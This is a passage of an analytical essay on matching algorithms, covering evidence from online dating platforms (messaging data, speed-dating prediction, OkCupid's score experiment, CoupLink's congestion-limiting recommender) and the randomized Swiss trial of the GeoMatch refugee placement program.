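Pilots of this kind need many groups, because everyone in a group shares the same circumstances. The Air Force trial had 40 designed squadrons over two years, but according to the study's simulations, it had only about a 60% chance of clearly detecting the expected benefit. A housing office with six shared houses could not learn much from a single round. A pilot also can't reveal effects that appear only when everyone is under the new rule. One that keeps quotas fixed, like the Swiss refugee trial, can't show the effect of changing them. After a successful pilot, the assigner could extend the rule in stages and keep some groups under the old rule for comparison.

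## Dating platforms: field data and experiments

A dating platform has thousands of users choosing every day, unlike a housing office with a few shared houses. Its logs also show which profiles each person looked at before choosing, whereas records of marriages and house moves rarely include the options people turned down.

### What messages reveal about preferences

In *Matching and Sorting in Online Dating*, Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely (2010) studied 3,004 men and 2,783 women who used an American dating site in Boston and San Diego in 2003. Users searched by age and location, read profiles and decided whom to e-mail, without a matchmaker.

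The study assumes that man *m* writes to woman *w* only if the value he expects from a match with her reaches his minimum standard:

*U(m, w) ≥ v(m)*.

Hitsch and colleagues assumed that if a man on a dating site read two women's profiles and wrote to one of them, he preferred her. They used more than 400,000 such decisions to estimate how much each trait mattered. Users preferred people of similar age and education, and of their own religion and ethnicity. The odds that a man would write to a woman were about 75% higher if student raters had scored her photo one standard deviation higher. For women writing to men, the figure was about 80%.

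This method fails if people avoid writing to those they like best because they expect a rejection. Suppose writing costs *k*, a rejection hurts by *r*, and she would accept him with probability *P*. He then writes only if

*U(m, w) ≥ v(m) − r + (k + r)/P*.

If *v* is 10 and both costs are 1, he writes to a woman with a 50% chance of accepting him only if he values her at 13 or more, and to one with a 10% chance only if he values her at 29 or more. His e-mails would then reflect his chances of being accepted as well as his preferences. But the estimated costs were too small to distinguish from zero, and even users with the least attractive photos wrote most often to people with the most attractive ones. Writing an e-mail took little effort, and getting no reply was normal, as happened with 71% of men's first e-mails.

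Hitsch and colleagues then used the estimates to rank each user's possible partners, ran deferred acceptance and compared the resulting matches with the real pairs. They counted two users as a pair if both had sent contact details or a phrase such as "let's meet", so the data do not show whether the two met.

| Trait | Correlation between partners, real pairs | Correlation between partners, simulated stable pairs |
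|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Looks | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Height | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Body mass index | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Income | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Education | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The patterns are similar, although the simulation used only first e-mails and no information about who paired up. Which side proposed made almost no difference. Deferred acceptance seemed to give people partners slightly higher on their own lists, by 4.6% of the list for men and 3.8% for women. But the method used to measure these gains exaggerates them. When the researchers tested it on pairs that deferred acceptance had produced, it showed an even larger gain, where there should have been none. A central matchmaker using these preferences would probably not have done better than free browsing.

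This result has a theoretical explanation. In 2003 the economist Hiroyuki Adachi showed that as the time and effort needed to search fall to zero, people who search on their own end up in a stable matching. Searching on this site took little effort, and people still sorted by age, looks and education. Similar people can therefore end up together even when they can easily meet others.

But preferences did not explain all the sorting in marriages. Among married couples in the same two cities, the correlation in education was 0.60. Hitsch and colleagues reweighted the site's users to resemble the local population and simulated marriages among them. The simulation reproduced many of the sorting patterns but predicted too little sorting on some traits, most clearly education. Some of the gap may come from search frictions, because many people meet their partners at university or at work, where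 most others have similar schooling.

These correlations describe groups, so two matchings can have the same correlations but pair entirely different people. To run the simulation, Hitsch and colleagues had to add a random number for each possible pair to represent everything the recorded traits left out. A matchmaker who promises compatibility has to predict how these missing factors affect each pair.

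### Predicting compatibility before people meet

Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?*, tried to do this in 2017. They gave 350 students a questionnaire on more than a hundred traits and preferences, including personality, values and the kind of partner they wanted. A week or two later, each student had about 12 four-minute speed dates and rated how much they desired each partner. The researchers split each rating into parts:

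A person's rating of a partner is the sum of the overall average, how much this person likes people in general, how much people in general like this partner, and what is specific to the pair.

Suppose the average rating is 5, Ana gives 6 on average, and Ben receives 7 on average. We would expect Ana to give Ben 5 + 1 + 2 = 8. If she gives him 9, the extra point is specific to the two of them.

The pair-specific part accounted for about 35% of the variation in ratings, more than either general tendency. Joel and colleagues used random forests, a machine-learning method that can detect complicated combinations of traits. The method predicted 4% to 18% of the variation in how much people desired others, 7% to 27% of the variation in how much others desired them, and none of the pair-specific part.

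On this evidence, an app can use a questionnaire to work out who is popular, but not who will suit whom. The participants were all undergraduates, and the researchers did not use photos, messages or past choices, which apps have. The part of attraction that is specific to a pair does not seem to be just noise. Herrenbrueck, Xia and colleagues (2018) estimated a model from another set of speed-dating data and found that attraction depended mostly on the tastes of the person judging, but tended to be mutual.

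Language models might detect what questionnaires miss. In *Love First, Know Later*, Shang, Yan and Liu (2025) had a model play both members of real speed-dating pairs, simulate their conversation and rate how well they got on. They measured accuracy partly by the chance that a method would score a pair who matched above a pair who did not, where guessing gives 0.50. When both methods used only information from before the dates, the simulation scored 0.60 and a simple logistic regression scored 0.61. On a second measure, the simulation scored 0.67 and the regression 0.66. The two methods therefore performed about equally, although Shang and colleagues write that the language-model methods beat the baselines.

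They also prove that their matching approaches the best stable matching as the simulated people come to behave like the real ones. The proof assumes that a few critical moments decide how a relationship goes and that people respond to those moments consistently. Even if both assumptions hold, the theorem does not show that a model can learn from a short profile how a particular person would respond.

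*Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) sets up a stricter test. The researchers have AI "twins" of real people meet four times per pair and compare these meetings with the real first calls of 355 pairs, which they kept out of the data used to build the method. The paper cites an earlier study in which descriptions of people's backgrounds and attitudes explained less than 10% of the variation in how they labelled text, so a twin could hold a fluent conversation without sharing its owner's taste.

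Language models have predicted the success of dates only weakly, even from real conversations. Matz, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?*, gave ChatGPT and Claude 3 transcripts of 964 speed dates. The models' predictions correlated at 0.12 to 0.23 with various measures of success, so they explained at most about 5% of the variation. Newer models may read transcripts better, but a matchmaker has to choose before there is a transcript, and a profile may not contain the information it needs.

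### How a match score can change the outcome

In 2014 the dating site OkCupid tested whether its match scores worked because they were accurate or because people believed them. The site calculated the scores from users' answers to questions. Its co-founder Christian Rudder reported on the company's blog that it had told pairs with a real score of about 30% that they were a 90% match. It also told some good matches that they were bad ones. The site measured the share of first messages that led to a conversation of at least four messages.

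| Real score | Told 30% | Told 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 17% |
| 90% | 16% | 20% |

Falsely labeling a low-scoring pair as a good match raised the chance of a conversation by 7 percentage points. Among pairs told their score was 30%, a high real score raised it by 6 points. So the label had about as much effect as whatever the score measured. The blog post gave no margins of error, and exchanging four messages is far from forming a relationship. OkCupid told the users their correct scores only after the experiment.

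If an app tells Ana that Ben is an excellent match and she replies to him, her reply is weak evidence that the prediction was right, because being told so may have prompted it. An algorithm that learns from such replies may become more confident without becoming more accurate. To separate the effect of showing a score from the effect of compatibility, the app would have to hide or randomize the scores for some pairs, as OkCupid did.

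### Congestion and effective dates

Even accurate predictions can cause congestion, which occurs when a system directs too many people to the same few others. *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem on CoupLink, a Japanese dating service that has had more than 1.5 million users. Men there usually send the first like, and women decide whether to return it. The study calls a mutual like a "date", although it only lets two people exchange messages.

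CoupLink uses machine learning to predict four probabilities for each man *i* and woman *j*, and multiplies them to get a dating rate:

*dating rate = (i logs in) × (i likes j) × (j logs in) × (j likes i back)*.

If these are 50%, 20%, 60% and 30%, the dating rate is 1.8%. The existing system, with some adjustments, showed each man the women with whom he had the highest rates. A woman who logs in every day and likes nearly everyone back has a high rate with almost every man, so the system showed her to a great many of them.

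Thirty mutual likes in one day are unlikely to become thirty relationships. Sekiya and colleagues therefore count "effective dates", on the assumption that a woman with several dates in a day picks one at random to pursue. If she has *X* other dates, a given man's chance is 1/(1 + *X*). When *μ* is the number of dates she can expect that day, his average chance is approximately

*(1 − e^−μ)/μ*.

| Dates she expects (*μ*) | Chance that she pursues a given date | Effective dates |
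|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 63% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 32% | 0.95 |

Suppose one woman expects three dates and two others expect none. Together they have 0.95 effective dates. If each expected one date instead, they would have 3 × 0.63 = 1.9, twice as many from the same number of mutual likes. Sekiya and colleagues assume that women choose at random, which is unrealistic, only as a simple way to model how crowding reduces effective dates.

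Their remedy, exposure-constrained deferred acceptance, limits how many dates each woman can expect. It works as follows:

1. List every possible pair from the highest dating rate to the lowest.
2. Go down the list and recommend each woman to each man, unless his list is full or she has reached her limit.
3. If a recommendation would take her over the limit, make it with a probability low enough to keep her within it.

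Ordinary deferred acceptance would limit the number of men who see a given woman, but a hundred men who will mostly ignore her create less crowding than twenty who will nearly all like her. The short procedure gives the same result as full deferred acceptance because both sides are ranked by the same number, so nobody later in the list can displace anyone earlier. The recommendations are therefore stable according to CoupLink's predicted rates, which may differ from what users want.

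Sekiya and colleagues simulated a market of about 8,000 men and 5,000 women with a limit of 1.5 expected dates a day. The new system produced 21% fewer dates than CoupLink's existing system but 7% more effective dates. A woman's chance of at least one date rose from 8.6% to 9.3%, while a man's fell from 4.9% to 4.0%. Whether the new system is better depends on how little men value dates with very busy women.

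### The regional test

A platform cannot easily test such a system by giving it to a random half of its users, because men in one half would write to women whom men in the other half also see. *Experimental Design for Matching* (Wang, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose the old rule pairs Ana with Ben and Chloe with Dan, and the new rule pairs Ana with Dan and Chloe with Ben. Pairing Ana with Dan rules out both old pairs. Wang's solution is to trace each chain of conflicting pairs and randomize along it, so that each choice depends on the one before.

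CoupLink switched a whole region instead. From 13 to 26 January 2026, users in Kanto, the region around Tokyo, got the new system, while users in Kansai and Tokai, which include Osaka and Kyoto, kept the old one. The estimated effect is a difference in differences:

*(Kanto after − Kanto before) − (Kansai and Tokai after − Kansai and Tokai before)*.

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both areas, such as a national holiday. The table shows the effects on users' behavior within two weeks of a recommendation, first for everyone and then without the most crowded 0.1% of "receiver-days" (one woman on one day).

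| Outcome | Everyone | Without the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Likes per woman | +0.264 | +0.334 |
| Dates per man | −0.002 | +0.003 |
| Effective dates per man | +0.002 | +0.003 |
| Women's chance of a date | +0.3 points | +0.5 points |
| Men's chance of a date | −0.1 points | +0.2 points |
| Messages per woman | −0.004 | 0.000 |

Across all users, the new system increased likes but had no clear effect on the chance of a date. Messages fell slightly, though the evidence for this is weak. With the top 0.1% excluded, the rise in effective dates was statistically significant, but the increases in the chance of a date were significant only at the 10% level, and messages did not change.

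The top 0.1% of women merit separate analysis. Before the experiment, they received 4.6% of all recommendations in Kanto. They liked men back unusually often, but their mutual likes led to an exchange of messages only about a third as often as other women's. Men therefore lost little when the system recommended these women less. Sekiya and colleagues got similar results when they excluded the top 0.5% or 1%.

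But the new system was designed to take attention away from these women. Excluding them leaves out the people most likely to have lost, so the second column can't show that users gained overall. The comparison also has only two regions, so an event specific to Tokyo that fortnight could look like an effect of the system. Sekiya and colleagues call the significance levels "suggestive" for this reason, but their abstract says that the experiment confirms the simulated effects. The full results support the narrower conclusion that the system spread likes more evenly, may have given most women a slightly better chance of a mutual like, and did not lead to more conversation.

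Because of congestion, a small trial can also overstate the benefits of advice or recommendations. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026), a study of high-school choice in New York, cites an experiment with online job-search advice in which the gains in employment and earnings shrank as more people received the advice. A dating app that tested a recommender on 1% of its users could likewise overestimate the recommender's benefits, because the other 99% would not yet be competing for the same people.

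### Who loses when two people match

A match also takes two people away from everyone else who might have wanted them. Flanders and Nungsari (2018), in *Quality Versus Fit*, argue that this externality makes people put too much weight on qualities that everyone wants and too little on how well two people fit.

Suppose everyone finds Ana and Ben attractive, and each is worth 3 to any partner. Chloe and Dan are each worth 1. Ana and Dan share a sense of humour, as do Ben and Chloe, which makes the two people in each pair worth 1 more to each other.

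| Couples | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana with Ben, Chloe with Dan | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Ana with Dan, Ben with Chloe | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Only the first arrangement is stable, because in the second Ana and Ben would leave for each other. They would each gain 1, while Chloe and Dan would each lose 3. An app could prevent this by never showing Ana and Ben to each other, but it would be working against them without telling them. Flanders and Nungsari show that hiding some matches like this can raise total welfare, though not always, since an app cannot make people accept the partners it does show them. The app would also have to know who fits whom before they meet, which Joel and colleagues could not predict.

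An app can also lower the total value of its matches by considering only the people using it today. Suppose Eva, Gita and Finn are on an app today, and Hugo will join tomorrow. Finn and Eva would be worth 10 as a couple, Finn and Gita 9, and Hugo and Eva 9. Hugo and Gita would reject each other. If the app maximizes the value of today's matches, it introduces Finn to Eva, for a total of 10, and Gita and Hugo end up alone. If it introduces Finn to Gita today and Hugo to Eva tomorrow, the total is 18.

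*Exposure Design for Two-Sided Platforms* (Ikegami, 2026) presents a general model of this effect. When a platform quickly matches its best pairs, the remaining users have fewer good options and may lower their standards. The number of matches can then rise for a while, which looks like success, but some people still cannot find a partner even with lower standards. Ikegami proposes that platforms maximize the total value to users of continuing to search.

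The evidence comes from a Japanese platform for doctors seeking short-term jobs, with 1,132 doctors and 2,446 postings. In the simulations, redesigning who saw what made both sides better off, but most of the gain came from showing people more options. When Ikegami held the number of postings each doctor saw at its actual level, the redesign did no better than the existing market. The platform is also an imperfect comparison for dating, because doctors return to it after each job, unlike people who are happy with the partner they found.

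### Roses, false details and edited photos

When people can send likes freely, the person who receives one can't tell whether the sender is serious. In an experiment published in 2015, the economists Soohyung Lee and Muriel Niederle worked with a South Korean dating company to test a way to show real interest. Participants could propose to up to ten people and attach a virtual rose to some of the proposals. Most had two roses, but a randomly chosen fifth had eight.

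A rose raised a proposal's chance of acceptance by about a fifth. It helped most when the proposer was more sought after than the recipient, who might otherwise have doubted that the interest was real. People choose carefully whom to send a rose, so this comparison could partly reflect their judgement. The random assignment of roses provides more convincing evidence. Participants given eight roses had more of their proposals accepted than those given two. The roses were free and signalled interest only because they were scarce. If an app sells extra roses, sending one may depend more on the sender's income than on their interest.

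Roses give people a reason to be honest about whom they like most, but no reason to describe themselves honestly. In the data that Hitsch and colleagues used, women reported weights 6 to 20 pounds below the national average for their age, and both sexes reported being about an inch taller than average. This is indirect evidence of misreporting, because some daters may really have been slimmer and taller. In 2008 Catalina Toma, Jeffrey Hancock and Nicole Ellison measured 80 online daters in New York and compared the results with their profiles. About four-fifths had misstated their height, weight or age, mostly by small amounts.

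Larger lies still happen. Marketplace's *How dating apps hope to win users back* (2026) quotes a woman in Chicago whose match was shorter than he had said and unemployed, although his profile listed a job. She began to doubt later profiles. A lie can therefore harm other users who are honest, because the person who was deceived trusts them less.

AI photo editing makes this problem worse because it makes it easy to look better in a photo. The estimates from 2003 suggest that if an edit makes a woman's photo one standard deviation more attractive, the odds that a man writes to her rise by about 75%, so the temptation to edit is strong. But this gain lasts only while most other photos are unedited. If almost everyone edits, they gain no advantage over each other, anyone who doesn't edit looks worse by comparison, and many first dates begin with disappointment.

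*Who Did I Swipe On?*, a study of how accurately people judge others from their dating profiles, found that people who were judged more accurately did not get more "yes" swipes overall. Individual judges were less likely to choose the people they had judged accurately. An algorithm that learns from swipes may therefore do little to favour truthful profiles. Ratings after a first date would be more useful, because by then the two people have seen each other in person. To find out how much edited photos matter, an app could require a random group of users to confirm their photos with live video, then compare the share of their first dates that lead to a second with the share among other users.

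### AI matchmakers and the single assigned date

George Washington University's *AI is Becoming the New Matchmaker* (2026) lists Tinder, Bumble, Facebook Dating, Grindr and the start-ups Known and Overtone among the companies introducing AI matchmaking, profile coaching or dating assistants. Some of these tools only help people write or choose, while Known replaces browsing.

The South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) describes the experience of Marie Lansley, a divorced woman in San Francisco who tried an AI matchmaking service. An AI voice interviewed her for about 15 minutes about her upbringing, personality, past relationships and what she was looking for. Weeks later, she received one match and a written summary of why the two might be compatible. He was not her type, and she was not keen on paying $15 to meet him.

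One bad match is weak evidence of how well the service works, but its design should reduce congestion, because nobody receives thirty introductions in a day. It also relies far more on prediction than a browsing site does. The men that Hitsch and colleagues studied looked at an average of 128 profiles each in three and a half months, so a poor search result wasted a few seconds of their time. But if one assigned date in ten leads to a second, and a new match takes three weeks, a user of this service can expect to wait 30 weeks for a second date.

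The service also learns much less about a user's taste from a refusal every few weeks than it would from 128 decisions about whether to write. The interview might make up for this, but the speed-dating studies suggest that what people say about themselves beforehand poorly predicts whom they will like. And if Lansley had liked her match, the summary might have been part of the reason, as with OkCupid's false scores.

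Users can leave easily, since they can refuse a match and try other apps, but they can't look for a better match within the service. Two people who would prefer each other to their assigned dates have no way to find out. A service could reduce this problem by offering three or four people at a time, but this would bring back some of the congestion that the service was meant to avoid.

The $15 fee works a little like a rose, since someone who pays it is probably serious, but it is harder on people with less money. A refundable deposit would also discourage people from agreeing to dates they do not mean to attend, and it would cost less for those who turn up.

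### Does revenue depend on users staying single?

A user who finds a lasting partner usually stops paying. This gives a subscription app a reason to make good matches slowly, but frustrated users stop paying too. Suppose a user pays *p* a month and each month has a chance *s* of leaving because she has found someone and a chance *f* of leaving because she has given up. The app can expect to earn

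*p / (s + f)*

from her in total. At $30 a month, with *s* at 5% and *f* at 10%, that comes to $200. If better matching raises *s* to 8% and lowers *f* to 4%, it comes to $250, so the app earns more by helping her. If *s* rises to 8% and *f* stays at 10%, it falls to $167. The incentive depends on how many people an app loses to disappointment, and on whether happy couples recommend it to their friends.

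Disappointment seems to be a serious problem now. According to Marketplace, the dating-app market's revenue fell in 2025 for the first time, and companies are adding AI features and live events to win back people who are tired of swiping. The decline gives companies more reason to improve their matches than they had when new users were plentiful, but it could also lead them to sell more to the users who remain. Grindr charges $120 a month for Edge, which uses AI to assess compatibility and recommend dates, while most extras on dating apps cost $15 to $50. Fewer than 10% of Grindr's users subscribe. Its chief executive describes it as a social network for gay people. Many of its users may have no plan to leave when they meet someone, so the conflict between good matches and revenue may be weaker there.

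Charging for each meeting, as Known does, gives a company a different incentive. The company earns nothing while a user waits, so it has a reason to arrange dates that people will accept. But it earns more from someone who goes on ten disappointing dates than from someone who needs only one.

None of this proves that any company holds back good matches. A company can also fail its users unintentionally by optimizing what it can measure. CoupLink treats a user's chance of getting a date as one of its most important indicators, partly because it affects whether people stay, but it defines a "date" as a mutual like. A company that wanted to know whether its app helps people find partners could ask users why they left, and ask again a year later whether they were still with someone they had met there. It could then randomly vary the recommender by region and compare how many lasting couples and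 how much revenue each version produced.

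## A randomized trial of AI placement: refugees in Switzerland

Refugees in Switzerland have to live in the canton that the State Secretariat for Migration chooses. The agency's test of GeoMatch is the first known randomized trial of an algorithm that matches refugees with places. It is the best evidence so far on whether an AI placement system achieves the results its backtests predicted, though only for employment.

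### How GeoMatch chooses a canton

GeoMatch handles each family or single refugee as one case, in four steps:

1. It predicts what share of the next 36 months each adult would spend in work in each of the 26 cantons. Every canton has its own model, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The inputs are gender, age, marital status, family size, nationality, native language and date of arrival.
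2. It averages the predictions for the adults in the case.
3. It looks for the assignment with the highest total employment across all cases, within the quotas. Each canton takes a fixed share of refugees, from about 18% in Zurich to 0.2% in Appenzell Innerrhoden, and the main nationality groups must be spread in the same proportions.
4. Because cases arrive one at a time, it simulates the cases likely to come later and recommends the canton that least disrupts the best plan for all of them.

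Because of the third step, a refugee does not always get the canton where she would do best. Suppose Zurich and Jura each have one place left.

| Predicted share of months in work | Zurich | Jura |
|---|---|---|
| Karim | 40% | 30% |
| Lina | 35% | 10% |

Karim would do better than Lina in Zurich, but GeoMatch would send him to Jura and her to Zurich, because that gives the higher total (30 + 35 rather than 40 + 10). The choice depends on how much each would lose by going to Jura instead of Zurich, which is 10 points for Karim and 25 for Lina. If both lost the same amount, either assignment would give the same total, and an algorithm could do no better than random assignment.

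The averaging in the second step was the Swiss agency's choice. The Netherlands is testing a version of GeoMatch that aims for the highest chance that at least one person in the family finds a job, according to Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *GeoMatch/MisMatch*. Suppose a husband and wife have chances of 60% and 10% in one region and 35% each in another. The averages are equal. But if the two chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them works is

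*1 − (1 − 0.60)(1 − 0.10) = 64%* in the first region and *1 − (1 − 0.35)² = 58%* in the second.

The Dutch rule therefore favours the region where one partner does well and the other badly. Men were more likely to work in the data used to train the program, so the partner who does well will often be the husband.

### What the backtests promised

GeoMatch's developers published their first backtests in 2018. The American backtest predicted that the program would raise refugees' employment rate by 13.2 percentage points from a base of 33.7%, a relative gain of 39%. The Swiss one predicted a rise from 15% to 26%, a relative gain of 73%.

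Those estimates may have been too high, because the developers used the same model to choose places and to judge the result. Suppose a refugee has a 30% chance of work in each of three cities, but the model estimates 25%, 30% and 38%. The program sends her to the third city, and the backtest shows a gain of 8 percentage points that does not exist. An optimizer tends to pick the options that the model overrates, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

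Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, tested how large the error could be. They simulated 33,000 past refugees and 43 American locations, using the formula

*chance of work = ½ × (effect of the refugee's background) + ½ × (effect of the location)*.

Under this formula, a good location helps everyone equally. Moving one refugee there means moving another out, and the gain and loss cancel, so no assignment can raise total employment. The 2018 method nevertheless estimated gains of around 60%. A large gain in such a backtest is therefore weak evidence, because the method can show one even when no gain is possible. As Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the real program was ineffective.

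*Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026), the developers' reply, rechecks the American estimate using methods that rely less on the model, or not at all. The simplest method includes only refugees whom the resettlement agency happened to send where the program would have sent them, and gives more weight to those who had been unlikely to go there. On the original data, three such methods estimated gains of 9.6 to 14.2 points, close to the first estimate, but two of the three 95% confidence intervals included zero. On newer data, the simplest method estimated a gain of 4.3 points, with an interval from −7.0 to 15.7. Other versions of the analysis produced larger estimates, and most results were statistically significant. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the 2018 estimate. Their figures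 fit that conclusion but are too imprecise to rule out a much smaller benefit.

### The trial and its results

In the Swiss trial, a computer randomly assigned each eligible case to one of two groups. Half the cases received GeoMatch's recommendation, and the other half received a canton picked at random within the quotas, which resembles the agency's usual practice. The trial was double-blind. Officers saw both kinds of recommendation in the same format, and neither they nor the refugees knew which kind a case had received.

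The agency also split its quotas into two identical halves, one for each group, so the groups never competed for the same places. Each canton received almost the same number and mix of nationalities from each group.

Bansak and colleagues analysed 2,000 cases covering 2,156 adults. The adults were 28 years old on average, 84% were men, and most came from Afghanistan or Turkey. The developers of GeoMatch ran the trial themselves, but they registered their main outcome before they received any employment data, which came from employers' reports.

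| Outcome | Without GeoMatch | Effect in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first three years in work, all cases | 22.3% | +2.2 | 0.05 to 4.3 |
| Share of first three years in work, cases placed in 2022–2023 | 22.3% | +3.9 | 1.1 to 6.7 |
| An adult in work after 36 months | 47.7% | +5.2 | 1.1 to 9.2 |
| An adult held one job for six months or more | 40.2% | +5.6 | 1.5 to 9.6 |
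| An adult worked at any time in three years | 60.9% | +2.3 | −1.6 to 6.1 |

The first row shows the researchers' registered main outcome. A gain of 2.2 points is about 0.8 of a month of extra work over three years. The evidence for this gain is limited, since the interval barely excludes zero, and an analysis by individual adult instead of by case gives 2.0 points with an interval that includes zero. The researchers had not planned the measures in the second, third and fourth rows, but all the estimates are in the same direction. The program seems to have done more to get people into lasting jobs than to increase the number who ever worked.

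After 36 months, AI placement had raised the share of adults in work by 4.6 percentage points, from a base of 44.8%. The 2018 Swiss backtest had predicted a gain of 11 points. The relative gain was even further below the forecast, at about 10% rather than 73%, mainly because the base had tripled. Unlike the trial, the backtest had no nationality quotas and allowed a whole year's arrivals to be planned for at once, so the shortfall does not show how much the winner's curse had inflated the forecast. The trial does resolve the more serious worry that the benefit might be entirely an illusion, because it counted months that people actually worked, which a model's errors cannot inflate.

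The results offer less support for the Dutch version, which aims to maximize the chance that someone in the family does any paid work within a year of moving into their home. Alajak and colleagues point out that a single day's work would count. In Switzerland, the two groups had almost the same employment throughout the first year, and the effect on ever working was the weakest in the table. A program built for the Dutch target might do better on it, but the Swiss trial doesn't show this.

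### Why the gains disappeared during the pandemic

The estimated effect was close to zero for people placed in 2020 and 2021. Those placed in 2020 spent 99% of their first year under pandemic disruption, compared with 56% for the 2021 group and 1% for the 2022 group. Refugees in Switzerland often start work in restaurants and hotels, which the government repeatedly closed or restricted.

GeoMatch was trained on data from a period when these businesses were open. The developers retrained it about every three months, but it predicted employment over three years, so they could not use a refugee's full result until three years after she was placed. During the pandemic, GeoMatch still sent people to cantons near the top of their predicted rankings, but within the upper half of the ranking, people in higher-ranked cantons worked no more than people in lower-ranked ones. In the later cohorts, people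 in the higher-ranked cantons did work more, and the predicted gain of 3.0 points was close to the actual gain of 3.9.

Bansak and colleagues conclude that, because of the pandemic, the program's predictions no longer matched the labour market. It is also possible that the predictions were sound but so few employers were hiring that even a perfect match would have achieved little. Both explanations would produce the same pattern. Chance is a less likely explanation. It would produce a difference this large between the two periods about 4% of the time, or 7% without adjustment for refugees' backgrounds.

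An agency could try to detect such a failure sooner by tracking employment after six or twelve months. But these early figures could make a program that works look useless, because even in the good years the benefit appeared only after the first year.

### Effects on other people

Because the split quotas were the same for both groups, GeoMatch could not raise employment by sending more people to Zurich or by gathering Afghans in the cantons where Afghans do best. It could only change which individuals filled the places, so the gain came from those changes.

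That design can't measure effects on people outside the comparison, and it could miscount some effects within it. Suppose GeoMatch helps ten more refugees find jobs in Bern, and four of those jobs would otherwise have gone to refugees in the other group. The trial would record a difference of 14 jobs, although only six more refugees are in work. If those four jobs would otherwise have gone to local residents, the trial would record a difference of ten and miss the residents' loss. This displacement was probably small with 2,000 cases spread across a whole country, but it could grow if the program placed everyone.

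Bansak and colleagues estimate only one effect on others, the effect on the government's finances. They estimate that each extra month of work gains the government 1,950 Swiss francs through lower support payments and higher taxes and contributions. Running the program costs about 50 francs per adult, and the benefit is roughly 27 times that cost. This ratio leaves out the cost of developing the program and any losses to other workers. But if half the jobs came at the expense of other people, at a similar cost to the state, the benefit would still be about 13 times the cost.

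Full deployment could produce better or worse results than the trial. In the trial, the program had only half the places to work with, and a larger pool would let it find better combinations. But full deployment would also change who lives near whom. If the program sent young single men to some cantons and families to others, refugees would live among a different mix of people from those in the training data. The Air Force Academy's designed squadrons failed after a change of this kind, although a canton is much larger than a squadron and its residents have more choice of company.

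### Few moves, and few ways to move

In only 5.4% of the cases placed without GeoMatch, someone moved out of the canton within three years, and GeoMatch had no detectable effect on this rate. Swiss law restricts such moves, so the low rate is not evidence that people were content. In the Netherlands, about 20% of refugees move to another region, according to a 2018 government study that Alajak and colleagues cite. The two countries differ in many ways, but the gap is another reason not to treat the Swiss rate as a measure of satisfaction.

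The restrictions are a political choice. Swissinfo's *Swiss House backs easier access to labour market by third-country nationals* (2026) reports that one chamber of parliament supported a bill in the autumn to make it easier for people with S status to change cantons if they have a job. The trial did not include people with S status, a form of temporary protection held mostly by Ukrainians. If parliament gave other refugees the same freedom, their moves would begin to show which placements they disliked. But the records still wouldn't show which placements people without jobs disliked, because they would have to stay.

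Even where refugees do move, a program may not learn from it. The developers of the Dutch version left out of the training data anyone who had moved to another region, because it was unclear which region should get the credit for their later employment. Alajak and colleagues object that this removes the evidence of poor matches.

The trial also cannot show whether the assignment was stable. The agency did not ask refugees where they wanted to live, so nobody knows how many pairs of families would have liked to swap cantons. Two families of the same size and nationality could have swapped without affecting any quota.

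However, nobody can gain by misreporting preferences that the agency ignores, and most of GeoMatch's inputs are basic facts in an official register. If the agency collected more information, as some of the program's critics recommend, this protection against misreporting would weaken.

### Does the program treat groups fairly?

In *Beyond Proxy Variables*, Strasser Ceballos, Novotny and Kern argue that GeoMatch relies too heavily on characteristics such as sex and nationality, which stand in for things that affect employment more directly, such as work experience or caring for children. They reviewed 25 studies of refugees in Germany to find such factors, then added them to a GeoMatch-style model of refugees who arrived in 2016 and 2017. The model became about 4 percentage points more likely to rank a refugee who found work above one who did not, even when it used only information that an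 agency could collect on arrival.

The model with GeoMatch's original inputs was also worse at identifying who would find work among women, people born in Iraq and members of less common religions. This kind of error doesn't always affect placement. If the model underestimates Lina's chances by 10 points in every canton, GeoMatch still sends her to Zurich. But if the model doesn't predict that she would do much better in one canton than another, she loses the benefit of matching. Strasser Ceballos and colleagues found that replacing protected characteristics with more direct information narrowed the gaps between groups without making the simulated placements worse.

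In an interview in RESET's *The First Location Is a Stumbling Block or a Stepping Stone*, Michael Hotard of the GeoMatch team says the team always tests the program's predicted impact on different subgroups. These tests are useful, but a predicted impact can be wrong for the same reasons as a backtest. The trial measured real outcomes, but only 16% of the adults were women, too few to estimate the program's impact on women precisely.

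Better information could also bring back misreporting. Some of the new variables, such as whether a refugee intends to work, are self-reported. If refugees learned that restaurant experience made placement in Geneva more likely, some would falsely claim it. An agency could ask for documents, but many refugees left theirs behind.

In Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*, Kinan Alajak makes the broader accusation that the program eventually places people with fewer opportunities in areas where their prospects are already limited. Maximizing total employment does not necessarily do this, since Lina gets Zurich even though her prospects are worse than Karim's in both cantons. But it can happen when people with good prospects also gain most from a good location. If Karim's chances were 60% in Zurich and 30% in Jura, and Lina's were 20% and 10%, sending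 Lina to Jura would give the highest total.

Among cases placed in 2022 and 2023, 34.4% of those with a GeoMatch recommendation had no work in three years, compared with 39.0% of the others. The people with the worst outcomes therefore did not do worse as a group, although individual refugees may have done worse than they would have under the old system. Nobody can identify them, because each person was placed only once.

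Employment is also only one way to judge a placement. Strasser Ceballos and Kern (2025) simulated GeoMatch on German survey data and found that the gains differed substantially when it optimized for social integration instead. A refugee with a job counts as a success in the Swiss trial even if she knows nobody in the canton.

### Can a refugee contest the decision?

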